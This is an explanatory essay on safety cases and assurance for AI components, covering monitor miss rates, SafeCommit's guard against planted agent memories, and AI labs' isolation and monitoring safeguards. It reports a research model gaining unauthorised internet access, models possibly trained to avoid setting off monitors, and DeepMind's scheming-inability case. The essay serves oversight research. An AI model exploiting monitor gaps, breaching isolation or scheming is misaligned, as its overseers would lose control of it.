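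Testing can establish how often a detector misses particular kinds of unfamiliar input, such as fog or new obstacle shapes. But the testers have to choose those kinds in advance, and the result does not apply to kinds they did not think of. A detector that flags 99% of foggy images may flag none of the images taken through a cracked lens.

A monitor can also make the opposite mistake and treat a rare but real event as a fault. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997. One of its monitors treated any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as a sign of a fault in the data system. When the aircraft actually rolled that fast, the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' main displays went blank for a while. The monitor worked as specified, but the specification assumed that such data must be wrong, and that assumption failed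 in an emergency, when the pilots most needed their instruments.

### Formal rules for language-model agents

The same structure appears when software checks a language model against formal rules. Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days if the product is unopened:

return allowed ↔ (days ≤ 30) and not opened.

A customer writes, "I bought these headphones twelve days ago and tried them on once." A chatbot replies that the customer can return them. To check the reply, a language model translates the conversation into logic. A solver, a program that decides whether formal statements are consistent, then compares the translation with the rule. The solver rejects the reply if the translation is "days = 12, opened = true". But if the model misses "tried them on once" and writes "opened = false", the solver proves the reply correct.

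Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, part of its Bedrock service for building AI applications, combine a formal solver with language models. A language model helps turn a policy document into formal rules, which people can review, and a language model also translates the text to be checked into formal statements. Only the solver's reasoning can be proved correct. Whether the formal rules and statements mean the same as the original text has to be tested, and any accuracy figure for the translation describes performance on the kinds of text tested.

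A developer can translate the same text several times and accept the result only if the translations agree. This removes many random errors, but it doesn't help if every translation contains the same misunderstanding, for example because the policy is ambiguous about whether trying on headphones counts as opening them.

For agents, which use tools and can change things outside the conversation, a monitor may have to label events instead of translating sentences. Take the rule that an agent may not send customer data outside the company without a manager's approval. The monitor needs three facts:

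| Fact | Possible source | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient is outside the company | Ordinary code that compares the address with a list | A proof about the code, if the list is right |
| A manager has approved the message | A signed record | A proof about the code, if only managers can sign |
| The message contains customer data | A classifier that reads the text | A measured miss rate |

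The formal rule is trivial to evaluate once all three facts are available. But if the classifier misses 2% of messages with customer data, and the agent tries to send 500 such messages without approval, about 10 will get through. A designer can avoid this by changing the rule. If the agent may not send *any* message outside the company without approval after it has opened the customer database, ordinary code can check every fact. The new rule blocks many harmless messages, but it no longer depends on a classifier. (It does depend on there being no other place where the agent could find customer data.)

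### When nobody considered the true situation

Akewar and Ranjan (2026), in *SafeCommit*, propose a monitor for agents that act on stored memories, which may be out of date or planted by an attacker. In their example, an agent has to delete temporary files and send a completion note. According to its memory, the folder /work/run/latest is disposable and a certain address is the approved recipient. The monitor lists possible situations, which the paper calls worlds:

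| World | Delete the folder? | Send the note? |
|---|---|---|
| Both memories are correct | Safe | Safe |
| The folder now contains shared results | Unsafe | Safe |
| The address is outdated or planted | Not stated | Unsafe |

The monitor discards worlds that contradict firm evidence or whose implausibility score exceeds a threshold set by conformal prediction. It permits an action only if the action is safe in every remaining world. While all three worlds remain, the agent may neither delete the folder nor send the note. The monitor then chooses a harmless check that could rule out the worlds in which those actions are unsafe, such as looking up who owns the folder or whether the address is still authorised. If no check is useful enough, the agent waits, asks a person or gives up.

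An unsafe action can get through if the true world is missing from the final list. Akewar and Ranjan separate two ways for this to happen. With probability β, nobody proposed the true world in the first place. If it was proposed, the threshold wrongly removes it with probability at most α. Therefore

P(unsafe action) ≤ β + (1 − β)α.

Data from past cases can calibrate α but can't reduce β, because no threshold can retain a world that was never on the list. The previous section's Bayesian bound gave no guarantee if the true hypothesis was missing. Here, the same gap has a probability, so a safety argument can at least include it.

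Akewar and Ranjan tested the monitor in a simulator with three to six worlds per case and α = 5%. When the true world was always among those proposed, the monitor let an unsafe action through in 2.6% of cases, compared with 41.2% for an agent that acted on the most plausible world. Without the harmless checks, the rate of unsafe actions was about the same, but the agent completed only 44.7% of its tasks instead of 97.4%.

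They then removed the true world from the proposals in some cases:

| True world never proposed (β) | Unsafe actions | Simplified bound, α + β |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| 5.0% | 6.2% | 10.0% |
| 10.1% | 10.1% | 15.1% |

In the last row, the rate of unsafe actions is twice the 5% target, although the calibration is the same as in the first row. The agent never fell back on waiting or asking a person in these tests. With the true world missing, the remaining worlds could all indicate the same wrong action, so the monitor detected no problem.

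The simulation confirms the arithmetic, but it does not show how large β would be for a real agent. Akewar and Ranjan suggest estimating β by auditing the proposed worlds against cases where the truth is known. If a language model proposes the worlds, β is the miss rate of an uncertified learned component. The theorem also assumes that the monitor correctly determines which actions are safe in each world. In the simulation, this information was supplied by hand, but for a real office or computer network, someone would have to write rules or train another model to provide it.

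The bound covers one action, but an agent may take many. Akewar and Ranjan suggest dividing a total risk budget among the actions. To keep the total risk of 20 actions within 5%, each could carry at most 0.25%. More calibration data and a stricter threshold could bring α down to that level. But if in 2% of cases nobody proposes the true world, β alone is eight times the allowance per action.

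## What should an honest safety case say about the learned part?

The bound α + β from the last example helps someone decide whether to deploy an agent only if they know which number came from data. Engineers in several industries present such information in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted them.

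### Where the proof belongs

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system and breaks it down into smaller claims. An argument explains why the smaller claims together imply the larger one. At the bottom is the evidence, such as test results and proofs, along with assumptions that have no evidence of their own. Good safety cases also record doubts, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. For the braking car, a short version might look like this:

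```
Claim: on dry motorways by day, the car does not hit stationary obstacles
 │
 ├─ 1. If A, B and C hold, the car stops in time             ← proof
 ├─ 2. A: it starts over 25 m away, at 20 m/s or less        ← assumption
 ├─ 3. B: full braking takes off at least 8 m/s per second   ← brake tests
 └─ 4. C: no estimate is more than 3 m too high              ← image tests
          Doubt: few test images show low sun
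```

The proof supports only the first of the four smaller claims, and the claim at the top needs all of them. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for AI systems in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests on evidence with no argument in between. Engineers would make the same mistake if they attached the braking proof directly to the claim at the top.

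The words "on dry motorways by day" are part of the claim. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) also limits its top-level claim to a system "operating within its defined scope". If the car drives into fog, the claim no longer covers it, so the safety case has to explain how the car or its driver will notice the fog.

Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers tend to write their safety cases after development, when their main remaining argument is that testing found no problems. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the final tests are only one part of the argument. For a neural network that processes camera images, the comparable decisions include which images to collect and how much accuracy to give up for easier verification. Developers who write the safety case at the end can still describe these decisions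 in it, but it's too late to use it to guide them.

### Current guidance on learned components

Published guidance generally calls for evidence that a learned component is accurate but does not require a proof. The University of York's AMLAS method, published in 2021, has six stages, from defining the component's role to putting it into service. Engineers work out what the network must achieve from what the vehicle must do. For example, "stop before the obstacle" might become "never overestimate the distance by more than 3 metres". They then argue separately that the data, the training, the tests and the installation support this requirement, which serves as the proof's premise.

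UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), an American standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, adds safety performance indicators that the manufacturer tracks in service. Each indicator links a claim in the safety case to a measurement and a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt.

The braking car could produce such an indicator itself. After it stops, it can measure the remaining gap with a short-range sensor and add the distance it travelled after each photograph, measured from its wheels. The sum is the true distance to the obstacle when that photograph was taken, so the car can count the estimates that were more than 3 metres too high. The count leaves out obstacles that the network never detected, unless another sensor or a collision reveals them.

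In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for road vehicles that use AI. It calls for a safety argument that covers the AI component from its requirements and data through monitoring after release. As a "publicly available specification" (PAS), it is guidance that ISO can later develop into a full standard.

Aviation authorities are still writing their rules for AI. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has released its first proposal for such rules (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*). The proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and networks trained by supervised or unsupervised learning (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation.

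EASA (2026) also invited comments until 12 August on a new issue of its technical guidance, the concept paper. The new issue adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. When the user is absent, a safety case can no longer include the premise that a pilot will notice when perception fails.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap separates networks that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. Test results for a fixed network at least apply to the network that will fly, but a network that keeps learning may soon differ from the one engineers tested.

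### Doubts and confidence

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and examining safety cases. Its goal is "indefeasible" confidence, which Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) define in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* as having no credible doubts left that could change the conclusion. In this method, a defeater is a recorded doubt. Engineers can refute it with evidence, change the claim so that the doubt no longer applies, or accept it as a remaining risk and explain why.

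If the doubt is that few test images show low sun, the engineers could collect 3,000 independent images that do and measure the errors. They could also exclude low sun from the operating conditions, but this raises a new doubt about whether the car can tell when the sun is low. If a second network detects low sun, the safety case needs to include its miss rate too.

Assurance 2.0 can also attach probabilities to claims. One method is to add up the doubts about the premises, just as one would add up their chances of failing. If confidence in each of the premises A, B and C is 95%, confidence that all three hold is at least 85%, and it could be as high as 95% if all the doubts have the same cause.

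*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) objects that simple calculations of this kind leave out how claims depend on each other. In its example, detecting incidents, revising the safety case and taking the AI system offline may all depend on the same team and budget. The method lets assessors adjust the values by hand to account for these links, but then the result depends on their judgement.

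When every claim has to hold, shared causes make the true confidence higher than the sum of the doubts suggests, so the simple figure is cautious. But when any one of several safeguards is enough, as with redundant sensors, shared causes make the simple figure too optimistic.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's criticism of AI assurance

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) reserve "assurance" for a justified claim that failures will stay below a stated bound, such as one failure in a million demands. They welcome the recent work that has made AI systems more reliable, but write that it "does not amount to assurance". For example, a lower error rate on test images doesn't by itself justify a bound on failures in use.

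Some researchers argue that very low failure rates require near-complete understanding of how a system works, which nobody has for a trained network. They therefore recommend surrounding learned components with simpler guards that engineers can verify. They regard guaranteed safe AI proposals as speculative.

They also acknowledge that in a car it is hard to build a guard that can perceive the road without a learned component. Their remedies include different kinds of sensor, layers of guards that end in conventional ones, and "micro-ODDs", which divide the operating conditions into small sets. They expect such designs to give strong assurance while assuming little about the learned parts. This is plausible when the last guard has its own simple sensor, but not when every layer depends on the same camera.

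Their idea of assurance "credit" is especially useful for writing a safety case. The credit an argument takes for a learned component is how much of the confidence in its conclusion comes from trusting that component. For example, a safety case takes no credit for a car's planning network if a verified brake stops the car whatever the planner does, but it takes full credit for the camera network if a wrong distance makes the brake fail.

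In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) begin by asking, "What is the system?" The answer matters because, as their 2024 report explains, many serious accidents happen even though every component meets its requirements, often because engineers drew the boundary of the system too narrowly. In Tempe, a complete account of the system would have included the human operator and the way automation affects attention.

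### A statement in eight parts

Engineers could summarise a guarantee's dependence on a learned component in eight parts:

1. The theorem, in plain words, with the system it describes. A car and a simulation of a car are different systems.
2. Every premise, marked as proved, measured or assumed. Someone other than the proof's authors should look for premises that nobody wrote down, such as Verdi's assumption of sufficient memory.
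3. The evidence for each measured premise, including the number of independent trials, the number of failures and the confidence level.
4. The operating conditions in which that evidence applies, and how the system detects that it has left them.
5. The effect if each premise fails. A small error might use up some margin or cause a crash, and sometimes nobody knows which.
6. The check that runs in service, if there is one, and its miss rate for dangerous failures. Engineers should also state whether it shares sensors or training data with the component.
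7. Whether anyone trained, searched or selected the system for outputs that the component rates well. If so, an error rate measured on ordinary cases may be far too low.
8. The overall claim that the other seven parts support.

The seventh part is the easiest to forget, because optimisation can make a component much less reliable without changing it. A check that wrongly passes 1% of unsafe plans can let through an unsafe plan almost every time if a planner searches hard enough. Similarly, engineers who build 50 versions of a controller and keep the one that scores best in a learned simulator may pick the version that benefits most from the simulator's mistakes.

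### Rewriting a headline

Suppose a company announces that "the braking system is proved never to hit a stationary obstacle". The closest published result is the grey-image benchmark that Akinwande and colleagues solved completely. The table gives the first seven parts for that benchmark.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Theorem | From every start in 6,536 of 10,000 cells of distance and speed, a simulated car stops within 11.9 seconds without reaching the obstacle |
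| Premises | All assumed: fixed braking rates, exactly known speed, harmless rounding errors, and distance estimates that the generator's images could also have caused |
| Evidence for the last premise | A comparison of generated images with 2,487 simulated camera frames, with no bound on differences between the estimates |
| Operating conditions | Distances of 0 to 60 metres, speeds of 0 to 30 metres a second, and no defined range of light or weather |
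| Effect if a premise fails | Unknown in general; a crash is possible |
| Check in service | None |
| Optimisation | Not stated for the grey version; for the colour version, the team fitted the image model to camera frames alone |

The headline is false even for the simulated car, because each of the other 3,464 cells contains a starting state that leads to a collision. The theorem also rests on two easily missed assumptions, that the controller receives the car's true speed and that nothing disturbs the car's motion, so it doesn't cover driving on a slope or a wet patch of road.

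The evidence about perception is thin. The generated grey images differ from the simulator's frames by a root-mean-square error of 0.186 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Akinwande and colleagues also plot the network's distance estimates for both kinds of image, but only the median and the middle half of the results, whereas the theorem depends on the extremes.

A failed premise could have serious effects. If the network never detects the obstacle and the controller never brakes, a car that starts 40 metres from it at 20 metres a second hits it at about 14 metres a second.

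A claim that the evidence supports would be:

> In a computer model with fixed braking rates and an exactly known speed, the car stops before a stationary obstacle from every start in 65% of the tested range of distances and speeds. Each remaining part of the range contains at least one start that leads to a collision. The result assumes that the camera network's distance estimates always stay within the limits of what it can output for pictures from one image generator. The published tests do not show how often this holds for a real camera, so the result gives no crash rate for a real car.

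Further tests could support a stronger claim, and the main one is simple. The generator's latent variables can change at every step, so the proof covers any sequence of estimates as long as each one is in the permitted range for its distance. Engineers can therefore drive a car towards obstacles, record the network's estimates and the true distances, and check whether each estimate is in its range. They don't need to compare images. But the latent variables vary very little, so the ranges may be narrow, and a real camera network's estimates might often fall outside them.

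Suppose it didn't, and in 3,000 independent approaches every estimate, brake reading and speed reading satisfied its premise. By the rule of three, the company could be 95% confident that at most one approach in 1,000 would violate any premise. If rounding errors are harmless, it could then claim with the same confidence that a real car, starting from the verified states and driving in the tested conditions, hits the obstacle in at most one approach in 1,000, which is a much weaker claim than that it never does.

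### How AI laboratories state such premises

AI laboratories have begun to describe their own safeguards in a similar form. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a combination of four protections: training a model to behave as intended (alignment), restricting what it can reach (isolation), blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring its behaviour. A 2026 article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, describes how the balance between them changes as a model moves towards release. The last column of the table adds a premise that the argument for each stage needs.

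| Stage | Main protections | A premise the argument needs |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolation and monitoring | The monitors notice when isolation fails |
| Use by employees | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | The model behaves at work as it did in tests |
| Public release | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation | The classifiers recognise dangerous requests from many kinds of user |

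OpenAI says of the first stage that alignment alone cannot yet be relied on to prevent harm during research, so its safety argument relies little on the model behaving well. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) points out that OpenAI also does not claim its isolation is impossible to breach. OpenAI tests the barriers by having teams of its own models try to get past them. These tests are useful evidence about what current models can do, but a more capable model might find a way through that they missed.

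The monitoring is harder to assess. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but that figure excludes the time before the order. On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to review it 3 minutes later, and the work stopped after another two and a half hours. OpenAI's system now pauses the work automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet, which removes the long human delay in those cases.

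The important number is the miss rate, the share of breaches the monitors fail to report, and neither EconoTimes nor 日本時事新聞 gives one. OpenAI could estimate it by staging breaches and counting how many the monitors report. If they reported all of 300 independent staged breaches, the miss rate for breaches of that kind would be below 1%, with 95% confidence. Real breaches might differ from the staged ones, especially if training had taught the model to avoid setting off the monitors. The seventh part of the statement would record whether that had happened.

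The argument depends more on the model itself once employees start using it, because it can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. Before giving employees access, OpenAI tests whether the model follows its intended behaviour and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Some tests replay records of earlier work with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In the eight-part statement, the premise about alignment is therefore measured, and its operating conditions are those of the replayed work and the other tests. Applying the results to a new employee task with new permissions requires assuming that these conditions cover it.

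OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But it describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

Google DeepMind published a more explicit argument in 2025, about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The claim was that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two premises:

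1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. DeepMind supported the second premise with tests on related tasks. In an external review, Barrett and colleagues found the first premise much weaker. It relied on a further claim that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled the evidence for this claim "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning.

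The reviewers also found counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost at least an estimated $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone. Their other main example, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, falls below their own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both were accidents, so they don't show that a scheming model would succeed, but the CrowdStrike failure caused severe harm without stealth, which is enough to contradict the claim as worded.

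The reviewers could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make any decision. They still praised the case for being unusually explicit about its argument and some of its weaknesses. This openness also made the review possible, because outsiders can't look for counterexamples to unpublished premises.

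### Three objections

This much disclosure would make some proofs look less impressive, and a developer might object that it makes a proof look worthless, particularly beside a competitor's simple headline. But the braking benchmark's result should look less impressive. In the earlier calculation, 3,000 approaches without a false premise gave a limit of one crash in 1,000. Counting 3,000 approaches without a crash would have given the same limit without any proof.

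The proof still has practical value. Engineers can test its premise about perception with a person at the wheel, without having to find out whether the car would crash. They can also reuse the test results with any other controller whose proof needs the same or wider ranges. If the premise is false, they can usually discover this before an accident happens. Individual companies can't solve the commercial problem, though. Regulators or large customers would have to ask every supplier for the same statement.

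Another objection is that the numbers in safety cases are invented. This is fair when an assessor assigns a probability to a premise without data. Barrett and colleagues tried to weigh DeepMind's evidence with confirmation theory, a formal account of how much evidence supports a claim. Doing so made them examine the evidence more carefully, but they did not find the output directly useful.

The eight-part statement avoids the problem by letting a premise be marked "assumed" instead of being given a number. Engineers can still calculate how reliable an unmeasured premise would have to be. Suppose a car is allowed to crash in at most 10 of 10,000 approaches, and tests of the brakes and speed sensor leave a risk of up to 2 in 10,000. The perception premise may then fail in at most 8 of 10,000 approaches. This figure is a requirement, so engineers can set it without guessing how good the network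 is. Showing with 95% confidence that the network meets it would take about 3,750 independent approaches without a failure.

The third objection is that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence. Safety engineers have long known about this problem and call a case that only confirms a decision already made "paper safety". *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* reports that experts disagree about how much safety cases will improve AI safety, and lists false assurance among the risks. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* argues that companies probably won't produce rigorous ones.

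Part of the remedy is to have someone write a counter-case, a structured argument that the system might be unsafe, as Barrett and colleagues did. According to Feakins and colleagues, authorities including the British Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected "risk cases", an older idea that was meant to replace safety cases. A counter-case within a review is less drastic, because the developer still has to show that the system is safe. The DeepMind review took six people one day a week for three months, or about four months of full-time work for one person, which is little staff time for a company that trains frontier models.

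Reviewers also need access. In November 2026, OpenAI named four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Barrett's team found serious gaps in the argument despite having little contact with DeepMind. But to check a monitor's miss rate, reviewers would need its records and a way either to find incidents it missed or to stage incidents and see whether it reports them.
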